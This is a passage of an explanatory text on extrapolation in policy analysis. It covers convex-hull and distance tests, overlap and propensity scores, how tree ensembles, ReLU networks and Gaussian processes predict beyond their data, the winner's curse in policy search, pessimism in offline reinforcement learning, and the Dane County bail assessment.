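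Each proposal has such a distance to every record. As a rule of thumb, a record is near if its distance is less than the "geometric variability" of the data, roughly the average distance between all pairs of records. The share of records that are near is then the measure to report. King and Zeng think records further away contribute little, and suggest giving them less weight or even dropping them, unless the analyst is certain that the model is right.

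Among the cities with bell-shaped records, about 35 percent are near the proposal that raises both levers and about 4 percent are near the mixed one. The ranking is the same as before, but 4 percent is less alarming than a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7. With 300 cities, about a dozen are near the mixed proposal. All of them have a charge that is high relative to the fee, but much less so than in the proposal.

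Because Gower distance is an average, it can also hide one extreme difference among many small ones. Suppose an analyst describes each city by its landfill levy and nine other characteristics. Past levies range from 0 to 10, and a city proposes a levy of 20. If the city matches a past case with a levy of 10 on the other nine characteristics, the distance between them is (10/10)/10, or 0.1, which would count as near in the data King and Zeng studied. A distance above 1 proves that a proposal is outside the hull, but proposals with much smaller distances can also be outside.

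### How far questions about democracy are from the data

King and Zeng applied both tests to the effects of democracy, which political scientists have studied for decades. They used data that the State Failure Task Force had collected to predict the collapse of states, with one record per country per year. The variables were the type of government, trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density and the effectiveness of the legislature.

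Researchers took all 5,814 country-years of full democracy or full autocracy and switched each to the opposite type, leaving the other variables unchanged. Only 28.4 percent of these hypothetical cases fell inside the convex hull of the observed data. The researchers counted an observation as near a hypothetical case if it was within a Gower distance of 0.1, because the data's geometric variability was about 0.12.

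| Switch | Country-years | Inside the hull | Data nearby, all switches | Data nearby, switches inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Hypothetically changing an autocracy into a full democracy led outside the hull far more often than the reverse. One likely reason is that some autocracies had higher infant mortality rates than any full democracy. Even when a switch between the two extremes stayed inside the hull, on average only about 8 percent of the records were near it.

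The results behind the averages vary widely between countries. About a quarter of the data were close to the counterfactual in which Hungary became a full democracy in 1989, just before it actually did, but essentially none were close to the same counterfactual for Saudi Arabia in 1996.

The calculation doesn't use the outcome, so it applies equally to studies of war, growth or state failure that use similar explanatory variables. King and Zeng looked for such studies and stopped at 20 after searching only the last few years of publications. They concluded that most findings in these fields depend heavily on the choice of model.

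A small share of a large dataset can still be a fair number of records. If the three types of government make up the whole dataset, 4.2 percent is about 300 country-years. But these come from far fewer countries, and a country usually changes little from one year to the next, so they contain less information than 300 independent cases would.

One remedy is to ask about a change closer to those on record. Democracy may itself raise national income, and if so, a country's level of democracy rarely changes while its income stays fixed. King and Zeng suggest asking about a joint change in democracy and income instead. For the cities, this would mean asking about a rise in both levers rather than in the charge alone. The data support that answer better, but it doesn't help a minister who can only change the charge.

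### The nearest record and the area of applicability

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they map soil or wildlife. They take measurements at some sites, use them with satellite and climate data to train a model, and then predict for everywhere else. One global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) covered central Africa without any samples from there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index to show where such predictions lack support. They note that the index isn't limited to maps.

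The calculation begins by standardising each variable and multiplying it by a weight wⱼ for its importance in the trained model. One way to estimate importance is to shuffle a variable's values among the records and see how much the model's error rises. The distance between cases a and b is then

d(a, b) = √( Σ wⱼ²(aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the standardised values. The index for a new case is its distance to the nearest training record, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training records. It is 0 for a case identical to a training record and has no upper limit.

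Suppose the record nearest to the mixed parking proposal is a city at (0.5, −0.5). With equal weights, the distance between them is 1.41 and the average distance between two cities is about 1.65, so the index is 0.86. In a dataset of 300 cities, most would have an index below 0.1 when measured from their own nearest neighbour.

The area of applicability is the set of cases similar enough to the training data for the model's measured error to apply. That error normally comes from cross-validation, in which the analyst divides the records into groups, or folds, and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for every training record, using the nearest record in a different fold, and set the area's threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the average error inside the resulting area matched the cross-validation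 error. Tests on held-back data can show whether error keeps growing with the index in real applications.

The threshold is a convention, and it has already changed. Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, cites a 2021 version of the method that sets it at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.04 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.19. Two software packages also handle folds slightly differently and give slightly different values, so a borderline proposal could be acceptable in one but not the other.

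How the analyst forms the folds matters more. If the data hold 20 years of records for each of 50 states and the folds are random, most records have a close match in another fold, namely the same state a year earlier. The threshold is then very low, and the area of applicability covers little beyond what those states have already done. Keeping each state's records together in one fold raises the threshold and enlarges the area, but the estimated error within it is usually larger, and that is the relevant error for a new state.

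Meyer and Pebesma call their method a first attempt and list its problems. The weights have no formal statistical justification. The index also uses only the nearest case, so a proposal near one isolated case gets the same value as a proposal surrounded by cases at the same distance. Averaging over several neighbours would help.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models fitted to varied versions of the same data, doesn't work as a substitute for measuring distance from the data, though many analysts use it to judge uncertainty. In a random forest, a popular ensemble of decision trees, each tree gives cases beyond the edge of the data the same prediction as cases at the edge, so the trees disagree no more far from the data than they do at the edge.

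### Estimating the chance of each action

When the question concerns a decision made case by case, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, analysts usually ask about overlap. This is the condition that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action:

0 < P(action | characteristics) < 1

The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics received a particular decision, such as release. If judges released similar defendants 1 percent of the time, 1,000 such cases would contain about ten releases, and any estimate of how these defendants behave after release would depend on those ten. If judges never released anyone like them, the data contain no direct evidence of how they would behave.

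The propensity score is useful because it reduces many characteristics to one number, so an analyst can compare released and detained people on a simple chart. But the analyst has to estimate the score, usually with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability. This model always returns a probability above zero, even for a kind of defendant no judge has ever released. That probability may be extrapolated from other kinds of defendants, so the score can fail to reveal where a policy goes beyond the data.

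Analysts usually check an estimated score by seeing whether people with the same score have similar characteristics in both groups. Where the groups don't overlap, this check fails even if the score is correct. King and Zeng describe the problem as circular, because analysts have to remove the cases without overlap before checking the score, but need a reliable score to find them. King and Zeng recommend using the convex hull to remove those cases first.

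For a lever with many settings, such as a levy, the equivalent is the density of the data, which is the number of records per unit of space around the proposal. Analysts can estimate it by counting the records in a small window, but this has the same drawbacks as averaging outcomes in a window. The estimate depends on the window's width, and it needs far more data when there are many variables.

### Is the hull test too strict?

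The political scientists Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected that King and Zeng's hull test was "too conservative." They proposed counting a case as extrapolation only if it could never occur in the population from which the records come. In their simulations, the treated and untreated groups came from the same population, so by this definition there should have been no extrapolation. Yet the test placed more cases outside the hull as the number of records fell or the number of variables rose.

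King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that almost nobody knows the population distribution, so the alternative replaces a check with an assumption. Suppose the records have values of 0, 1 and 3. If an analyst assumes they come from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, then 200 is a possible value, so a prediction at 200 would not count as extrapolation. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, every number is possible, so no prediction would count as extrapolation.

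They also reran the simulations and measured the average distance from each case to its closest match in the other group. This distance also grew with fewer records or more variables, so the hull test was detecting a real scarcity of data. Dividing each of ten variables into ten bands gives 10 billion combinations, and 1,000 records can fill at most 1,000 of them.

King and Zeng seem right about the definition, because a test that depends on an assumed distribution can't guard against a bad assumption. They accept that the alternative can be reasonable for someone who is sure of the population and of the model's form and stability in the new case. The objection about strictness is harder to dismiss, because two cases can be far apart on variables that hardly affect the outcome.

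The machine-learning researchers Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) take the objection much further in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue that with more than about 100 variables, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point is inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and 0 if N is below it. As a rough guide, a dataset needs about 50 records to reach this threshold for 20 variables, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100.

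Most of the space in a high-dimensional region is near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out. A two-dimensional disc has 81 percent of its area within nine-tenths of a radius from its center, while a 100-dimensional ball has less than 0.003 percent of its volume within that distance.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in image collections. They ran pictures through a trained neural network, picked some of the 512 numbers it produced for each picture, and tested whether new pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. For ImageNet, with a million training pictures, 90 percent of new pictures were inside when they used ten of the numbers, 26 percent with 20 and 1 percent with 30. Since such networks classify new pictures very well, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor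 of accuracy.

This is a good argument against using the hull with hundreds of variables, but it gives little reason to trust predictions about new policies. The new pictures are outside the hull, but they come from the same source as the training pictures and so are still inside the support. King and Zeng had used the hull as a cautious stand-in for the support because the hull contains the support when there are enough records, but Balestriero and colleagues show that this can take trillions of records. A levy five times higher than any on record is outside both the hull and the support, so the success of image classifiers on familiar kinds of picture is no evidence of how well a model would predict the levy's effects.

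Yousefzadeh and Cao accept that models extrapolate all the time but think the extent still matters. *Over-parameterization* (2022) makes a related point, describing the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited." Yousefzadeh and Cao find the point in the hull of the training data closest to each new case, which gives both a distance and a direction. For categories such as occupation, they can require the closest point to be a real category rather than a blend, such as half nurse and half farmer.

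In a census dataset for predicting income, 52 percent of 16,281 test cases were outside the hull of the training data. For 7 percent of the test cases, no training record had the same sex, race, country of origin, marital status and class of work. Most of the other cases outside the hull could be moved to it by changing only continuous variables, but the changes were large, averaging 29 percent for years of education and 27 percent for weekly hours. In a credit-risk dataset, 54 percent were outside the hull.

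Yousefzadeh and Cao's third dataset had about a million health records of US veterans with HIV, with 23 variables, and 15 percent of test cases fell outside the convex hull of the training data. The theorem suggests that, with 23 variables, roughly 130 training records should have been enough for new cases to fall inside, and the training set had 839,000. Real records are probably much more uneven than points in a ball, with long tails of very ill patients. This result supports their advice to test each case instead of judging by the number of variables. However, they base their argument for reporting the extent of extrapolation on the size of these gaps, not on evidence that the models made larger errors there.

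*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible even with infinitely many variables, if the function being learned meets certain conditions. But one of its main results uses a method that requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, which is often part of what the analyst of a new policy is trying to find out.

### Which variables count, and on what scale

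All of these measures depend on which variables are included, and adding one affects each measure differently. It can move a proposal from inside the hull to outside but never the other way, because any weighted average of the records that matches the proposal on the longer list of variables also matches it on the shorter one. Mahalanobis distance can only rise or stay the same. Gower distance falls if the proposal matches the records on the new variable, because the match lowers the average difference across variables.

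Adding a variable can put a proposal outside the hull even if the variable contains no new information. Suppose cities have charged every whole-euro levy from 0 to 10, and an analyst adds the square of the levy as a second variable. A levy of 4.50 was inside the hull before the change. Its square is 20.25, but any weighted average of the records with an average levy of 4.50 has an average square of at least 20.5. The proposal is therefore now outside the hull, though only by 0.25 on a variable that runs from 0 to 100. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale with data along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. King and Zeng advise adding squares and products only when the analyst knows that they belong in the true relationship.

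The distance also depends on the units used for each variable. The veterans' data include a severely ill man of 59 who was at a distance of 189 from the hull. Calculating the distance from the differences that Yousefzadeh and Cao list for him gives this figure only if every variable stays in its original units. A difference of 123 in platelet count then makes up 42 percent of the squared distance. His level of creatinine, a marker of kidney failure, was ten times that of the closest point in the hull, but it contributes less than 0.3 percent because creatinine values are small numbers. The choice of units affects how far outside the hull he appears to be, and even which point in the hull counts as closest, but not whether he is outside it.

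Standardising removes the effect of units, but an analyst still has to choose a scale, such as euros or the logarithm of euros. If past fines were 10, 100 and 1,000 euros and the proposed fine is 400, the nearest past fine in euros is 100. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the nearest is 1,000. Meyer and Pebesma note that taking logarithms would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could greatly change its area of applicability.

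Weighting variables by importance can help stop irrelevant ones from dominating, but it can also seriously underweight policy levers, because the model learns importance from past data. The congestion charge and the parking fee have moved together so closely that a model can predict past traffic almost as well from the charge alone. If it gives the fee a weight near zero, the index compares cities only on the charge, and the mixed proposal looks ordinary. A lever that has hardly ever moved also gets a low weight, since shuffling its values barely affects the model's error. Meyer and Pebesma allow experts to set the weights instead, which is probably safer for a lever that the proposal would change.

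## Computer experiments on learned models and on algorithms that search for the best policy

Researchers can test extrapolation directly on a computer because they can write the rule that generates the data. They train a model on one part of the range, then compare its predictions in another part with the true values. Different kinds of model behave very differently beyond their training data, mostly because of how they are built.

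### What each kind of model predicts beyond its data

Suppose again that cities have charged landfill levies between 0 and 10 euros a tonne, and that the waste index fell steadily from 100 to 80 as the levy rose. Three common kinds of model would fit these records well. At a levy of 50 euros, however, a tree ensemble would predict an index of about 80, a neural network with ReLU units would predict one near 0, and a Gaussian process might predict 90.

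The tree ensemble's predictions level off beyond the data, like those of the random forests described earlier. This happens because each tree sorts records with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the levy is above 9, and a levy of 50 gives the same answers as a levy of 10. The model therefore predicts the same outcome for both levies, even if the higher one would cause widespread illegal dumping. A tree-based model of driving speeds would level off in the same way below the lowest speed limit on record.

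In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for tabular data on 100 school maths problems, each turned into a table in which a program computes the outcome from the inputs. They trained each method on about 100 rows with low outcomes and tested it on the rows with the highest outcomes. The four tree ensembles got at most 0.2 percent of these answers right to the nearest whole number, because they can't predict anything above the highest outcome in their training data.

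TabPFN v2.5, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables, performed best of the nine. Its median R², the share of variation in the outcomes that its predictions account for, was 0.999 inside the training range and 0.76 beyond it. The share of exact answers fell from 39.5 to 7.8 percent. With sixteen times as many rows, that share rose by 22.5 percentage points inside the range but by only 0.4 beyond it. A levy forecast doesn't have to be right to the nearest unit, so the R² of 0.76, which is respectable, is probably more relevant to policy than the 7.8 percent.

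Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, answered every test question correctly in 72 of the 100 tables. But these tables contain no random scatter, and many of their rules are simple formulas. Records of real policies have a lot of scatter, which in the levy example hid the difference between a straight line and a slight curve. The test was also easier than predicting the effect of a levy of 50, because in about four-fifths of the test rows every main input stayed within its training range and only the outcome went beyond it.

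A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the function computed by a network of these units is made up of straight pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that outside the training data, the predictions of such networks quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero. The proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks, but experiments with other sizes showed the same pattern. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99. An analyst who uses such a network to avoid assuming a linear relationship is therefore still assuming one outside the training data.

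The networks failed on curved rules such as squares and square roots, but they could learn a linear rule correctly beyond the data if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied or when the data covered only some directions. This is a serious limitation for policy, where some settings have never changed and some combinations, such as a high congestion charge with a high bus subsidy, have never occurred.

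A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about the outcome, called the prior, and adjusts it near the records. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) explains that, under the usual settings, predictions far from the records return to the prior average and their uncertainty returns to the prior uncertainty. If an analyst starts with a prior average of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95 percent interval at a levy of 50 is about 70 to 110. This is far wider than the straight line's ±4.9, but it still excludes the predictions of model A (0) and model B (20), and it would be no wider at a levy of 500. The central forecast is also odd because it implies more waste at a levy of 50 than at 10.

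### Methods that extrapolate under stated conditions

Andonovikj and colleagues combine the two approaches in a model that uses a tree near the training records and shifts gradually to a Gaussian process as the Mahalanobis distance from them grows. In one test, the true rule was 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, the training inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the hardest test inputs lay between 1.3 and 2. The correct answers for those test inputs averaged 9.9, while the training outcomes hardly exceeded 6, so an ordinary tree had to be wrong by almost 4 on average. The hybrid had a much lower error, and its stated uncertainty rose with distance.

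A linear rule is about the easiest case, though. The hybrid also beat the plain tree on 14 of 20 standard datasets, but the researchers chose between two versions of the Gaussian process by their error on the test records, which biases the comparison in the hybrid's favor. They acknowledge that the prior and the fitted settings determine the direction and size of any extrapolation.

An earlier method from Netanyahu and colleagues makes its conditions more explicit. It treats a new case as a familiar starting point plus a familiar difference. A levy of 14, for example, is a levy of 8 plus an increase of 6, and the data contain both a levy of 8 and pairs of levies that differ by 6. The method assumes that the outcome is a sum of a few products, each multiplying a function of the starting point by a function of the difference. If the records also cover enough combinations and vary enough, then

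test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

κ measures how well the training combinations cover the test, M is the largest possible prediction, and σ reflects how much the functions vary in the data. With κ = 2 and M = 2σ, the test error could be 4,100 times the training error, so the guarantee is useful only when the training error is tiny.

The method has two further limits in the levy example. Levies between 0 and 10 differ by at most 10, so the method can reach a levy of at most 20. Models A and B satisfy the assumption about products but model C generally doesn't, so the analyst still has to justify the assumption with knowledge from outside the data.

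### Why stated confidence need not fall with distance

A classifier is a model that chooses between categories and usually reports a probability for its choice. Suppose a network predicts whether a city will meet its recycling target. It computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and converts the gap between them into a probability:

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If the gap is 1 at a levy of 10, the probability is 73 percent. Because a ReLU network continues in straight lines, the gap usually keeps growing as the levy rises. If it reaches 5 at a levy of 50, the probability is 99.3 percent, even though no city has charged a levy close to that high.

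In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that as an input is scaled up in almost any direction, a ReLU network's confidence in one category approaches 100 percent. To test this, they took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a classifier was 99.9 percent confident in its answer. They always succeeded. The typical multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on house numbers.

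They also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise. This raised the typical multiplier for the digits to 3 × 10¹⁵, but left it at 9.9 for a network that recognised 100 kinds of object. Radial basis function networks, an older design, behave better because each of their units responds only to inputs near a particular point. Far from all these points, the scores fade to zero and the network gives every category about the same probability. The theorem for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it matters less for a policy lever with a natural maximum, such as a percentage.

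An ensemble of neural networks can also make predictions seem more certain than they are. Its members usually share a design and a dataset, and differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they process the records. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on computer-aided engineering, warns that networks that reach nearly the same solution will give a narrow range of predictions even if that solution is wrong.

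*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The networks were accurate, and nine of them had almost identical errors of about 2.5 percent on held-back simulations. But they shared a bias that couldn't be detected from the differences between their predictions, so their combined 95 percent ranges contained the right answer only 42 percent of the time, and only 5 percent in the worst of five tests.

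*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement among models can depend on the training procedure instead of on what the data leave unknown. Suppose that no city has ever charged a parking fee, so the fee is zero in every record, and an analyst trains several linear models that include a weight for the fee. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, which is always zero here, so each model keeps its random starting weight for the fee, whatever effect a fee would really have. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the models' predictions for a fee of 10 will have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions will have a standard deviation of 10.

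Results from experiments with physical systems are mixed. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025), neural networks predicted the behaviour of atoms, and they disagreed less when the material was under extreme compression, far outside the training data. This is probably because the networks' units level off at extreme inputs, so the outputs of all the networks flatten together.

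*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. Every method's error rose sharply outside the training region, but the largest error wasn't at the farthest point. Disagreement among the ensemble's members followed this pattern better than the other methods' uncertainty, which depended only on distance, but the ensemble was still overconfident at the border of the data.

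*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) is the closest of these studies to policy search, because it tests learned simulators on different actions. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions resembled those in the training data and 0.03 when they were random. Disagreement was therefore useful mainly for familiar actions, where analysts need it least. Combining it with a measure of closeness to the data ranked the errors better.

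### How search selects the errors

The forecast for a single proposal may be too high or too low. But an algorithm that picks the proposal with the best forecast out of many proposals will tend to pick one whose forecast is too high. Researchers call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

Suppose there are 100 options, all exactly as good as the current policy, so each has a true gain of 0. The forecast errors are independent and normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 50 options near the data and 5 for the 50 options far from it. The highest of 50 such errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best near option appears to gain about 2 and the best far option about 11. A search for the highest forecast therefore picks a far option almost every time, and the large predicted gain is entirely forecast error.

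The far group doesn't have to be large. With 95 near options and only 5 far ones, the best near option scores about 2.5 on average and the best far option scores 5.8.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the case where an AI system picks among candidate changes to itself. If the errors average zero before selection, the winner's forecast exceeds its true value by an average of

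(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, κ is the expected highest value among that many standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the variation in forecasts that reflects real differences between options. In the example h² is zero, so the whole apparent gain is error. If the far options' true values also had a standard deviation of 5, h² would be one half. The best-looking far option would then score 15.9 on average, and about 8 of that would be real. So a search far from the data can find real improvements, but the forecasts alone don't show which of these two situations applies.

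A common check is to choose a decision rule with one model and evaluate it with another, fitted to separate records. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this isn't enough, because it deals with random noise but both models can still make the same systematic mistake. For example, if the truth follows model C, two straight lines fitted to different halves of the levy records will both wrongly predict that a levy of 50 ends landfill.

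Bastani and colleagues tested the usual method, which uses a predictive model to estimate a policy's gains, on a simulation of refugee placement in which no way of assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. The method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real placement data range from 22 to 75 percent. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 had relied on a predictive model in this way. The placement programmes may well work. After seeing the criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model.

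Those estimates come from methods that give more weight to recorded cases in which the actual decision matches the new rule. These methods avoid predicting outcomes nobody saw, but they need the probability of each past decision, and they can't evaluate an action that nobody took.

Engineers face the same problem when they search for new designs with a learned simulator. Dao and Nguyen (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, improved results by up to 9.6 percent by training smoother simulators. These simulators are less likely to make wild predictions, but their predictions can still be wrong.

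### Extrapolation error in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the errors can also build up over time, because the value of an action now depends on the estimated value of later ones. A standard method updates its estimates with

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The maximum is taken over all possible next actions, including ones that never occur in the data. Estimates for those actions are extrapolations, and taking the maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. If this adds an error of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the total error approaches 99.

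When a program overestimates the value of an action, it can correct the error if it is able to act in the real system, because it can try the action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate. A program that learns from fixed records can't make this correction because it can't try the action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot. They trained a standard algorithm on three fixed sets of records:

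- a varied set, which another program had collected over a million steps while acting with a lot of added randomness
- the records of a program that was learning at the same time, so that both programs trained on identical data
- a million steps from a program that had already learned the task well

The algorithm did much worse than the program that had collected the data in all three cases. The second result is the most striking because the only important difference was that the data-collecting program could test its estimates by acting on them. In the third case, the algorithm learned only from an expert's good examples, but it soon chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew out of control.

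*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on Atari video games, where the existing algorithms did worse than the decision rule that produced their training data.

### Pessimism and its guarantee

Pessimism means scoring each option by a deliberately low estimate of its value, with a larger reduction where data are scarce. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each forecast. The table shows the results for the 100 options.

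| Average score of the best option | Near the data | Far from the data | Group the search favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 2.25 | 11.2 | Far |
| Minus two standard errors | 0.25 | 1.2 | Far |
| Minus three standard errors | −0.75 | −3.8 | Near |

Subtracting two standard errors from each forecast is too little here, because the best of 50 forecasts is typically 2.25 standard errors too high. Subtracting three puts the best score in each group below zero on average, so the search would normally keep the current policy if its value is known to be 0. The right multiple depends on the number of options. With 10,000 in each group, the best forecast is about 3.85 standard errors too high, and even subtracting three would favour the far group. The opioid model described earlier allowed 14,641 sequences of measures, although the errors for similar sequences are probably related, which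 makes the effect smaller.

A pessimistic algorithm chooses the option with the highest low estimate. If every option's low estimate is at or below its true value, the chosen option is worth at least its own low estimate, and therefore at least the low estimate for the current policy. If the current policy's value is known exactly, that value can serve as its low estimate, so the chosen option can't be worse than the current policy.

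The condition has to hold for all the options at once. With 100 independent forecasts, the chance that none is more than two standard errors too high is 10 percent. For three standard errors, it is 87 percent.

Pessimism also requires accurate standard errors, and these are often wrong far from the data. Suppose an ensemble gives a standard error of 1 for the far options when the true value is 5. The best far option still scores about 8 after three of the ensemble's standard errors are subtracted, so the search picks it.

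Fujimoto and colleagues instead restricted the choice of actions. One network proposes actions similar to those in the records, another adjusts them slightly, and the program picks the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. They proved that a simpler version does at least as well as the decision rule behind the data when starting from any situation in the records. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that an action always has the same result in the same situation. Public policy meets neither condition well. The general idea of staying close to existing decisions has still been applied to public decisions, including in proposals for safe bail rules.

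### What caution costs

A cautious rule also rejects good options. In the earlier case, the far options' true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 5. If the search subtracts three standard errors, then about 43 percent of the time no far option scores above zero. The search then rejects the best-looking far option, even though its true value in those cases still averages about 6.5.

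If the analyst knew how much the true values varied, a better approach would be to halve every forecast for the far options. In this example, that would remove the expected overstatement without rejecting the good options. But that variation is hardest to estimate from the records for options far from the data.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, study a related trade-off between the size of an improvement and the strength of the evidence for it. The further a new decision rule departs from the old one, the fewer past decisions match it, and the noisier the estimate of its effect. They prove that the rule with the strongest expected evidence stays close to the existing one and makes only a small improvement. Raising the expected gain beyond that point weakens the evidence. An agency that insists on statistical proof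 before changing anything will therefore tend to make small changes, even when a larger one would probably be better.

Dubey and colleagues point to a similar risk in their design for a language model that sets monetary and fiscal policy. A penalty on large actions applies immediately, but their benefits may take several quarters to appear, so the model may learn to do very little before it tries a measure that works.

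### Searching with a simulator that is wrong

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the method's successes have depended on accurate simulators. Nobody knows the exact rules of an economy, so a program cannot practise on them as it can on the rules of chess. Several studies from 2026 examine what to do when the simulator is wrong.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for training a simulator. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate and still fail in one situation, and a search algorithm may find a decision rule that reaches that situation repeatedly. They propose training the simulator as a game in which one player looks for the decision rule whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts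 the simulator to reduce that gap.

In control tasks, this method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and the resulting decision rules performed almost as well as possible in the real system. However, it depends on collecting new data wherever the first player finds a weakness, which is practical for a simulated control task but much harder for a national tax.

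Another common precaution is to vary the simulator's settings at random during training, so that the decision rule has to work under many conditions. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, found a weakness in this for rules that hedge financial risk. If each simulated run keeps the same settings throughout, the rule gradually infers them and adapts. By late in the run it has lost most of its caution, so it does badly if market conditions then change. Rules trained in simulators whose hidden conditions kept changing stayed robust and did better on real market data.

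Another drawback of caution is that an agency that never tries anything new never gets new kinds of data. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that keeps placing the same order and selling out. It learns that everything it stocked was sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Updating the simulator with these sales doesn't help if demand has grown. If the untried order gets better by the same amount every month, the monthly loss keeps growing, and the shop loses about four times as much over 20 months as over 10.

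Testing an untried action also carries a risk, because the action may still be worse. Parikh and colleagues compare trying new actions everywhere with running a randomised experiment on a sample for a limited period. In the experiment, the operator sets a limit on the expected loss in advance. The experiment is preferable when mistakes cause large losses and conditions may not have changed.

They also simulated a fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator's advice by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive, continually updating the simulator from ordinary sales worked best if demand shifted at only a few machines and the shift was hidden. If demand shifted at many machines, strategies that included experiments did best in most scenarios. A government would probably learn less from experimenting with levies, because it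 usually has far fewer cities than this fleet has machines, and residents of one city can respond to a levy in a neighboring one.

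## Learning new rules from records of bail and intensive-care decisions

Courts and hospitals make the same kinds of decision thousands of times and record what happened afterwards. An analyst can use those records to estimate how a new decision rule would have performed. The records contain the outcome for each person about whom the new rule agrees with the judge or doctor, but if it disagrees, the analyst has to estimate the outcome from similar people who received the decision the rule would have made.

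Records can show how similar people fared under different decisions only if judges or doctors sometimes treated similar cases differently. Under a deterministic rule, the same characteristics always lead to the same action. For example, if a court's software flags every defendant with four or more risk points and nobody with fewer, the records contain no unflagged five-point defendants, so overlap fails completely. Deterministic rules are common in government because officials often prefer fixed formulas, which are easy to explain and check.

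### The bail experiment in Dane County

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied a fixed formula of this kind, the Public Safety Assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment helps judges decide at a first hearing whether to release someone who has just been arrested. It scores the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. It then recommends either a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or cash bail.

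The violence score is a yes-or-no flag. The points behind it, which Ben-Michael and colleagues list in a February 2022 draft of the study, are:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current charge is violent, defendant over 20 | 2 |
| Current charge is violent, defendant 20 or younger | 3 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
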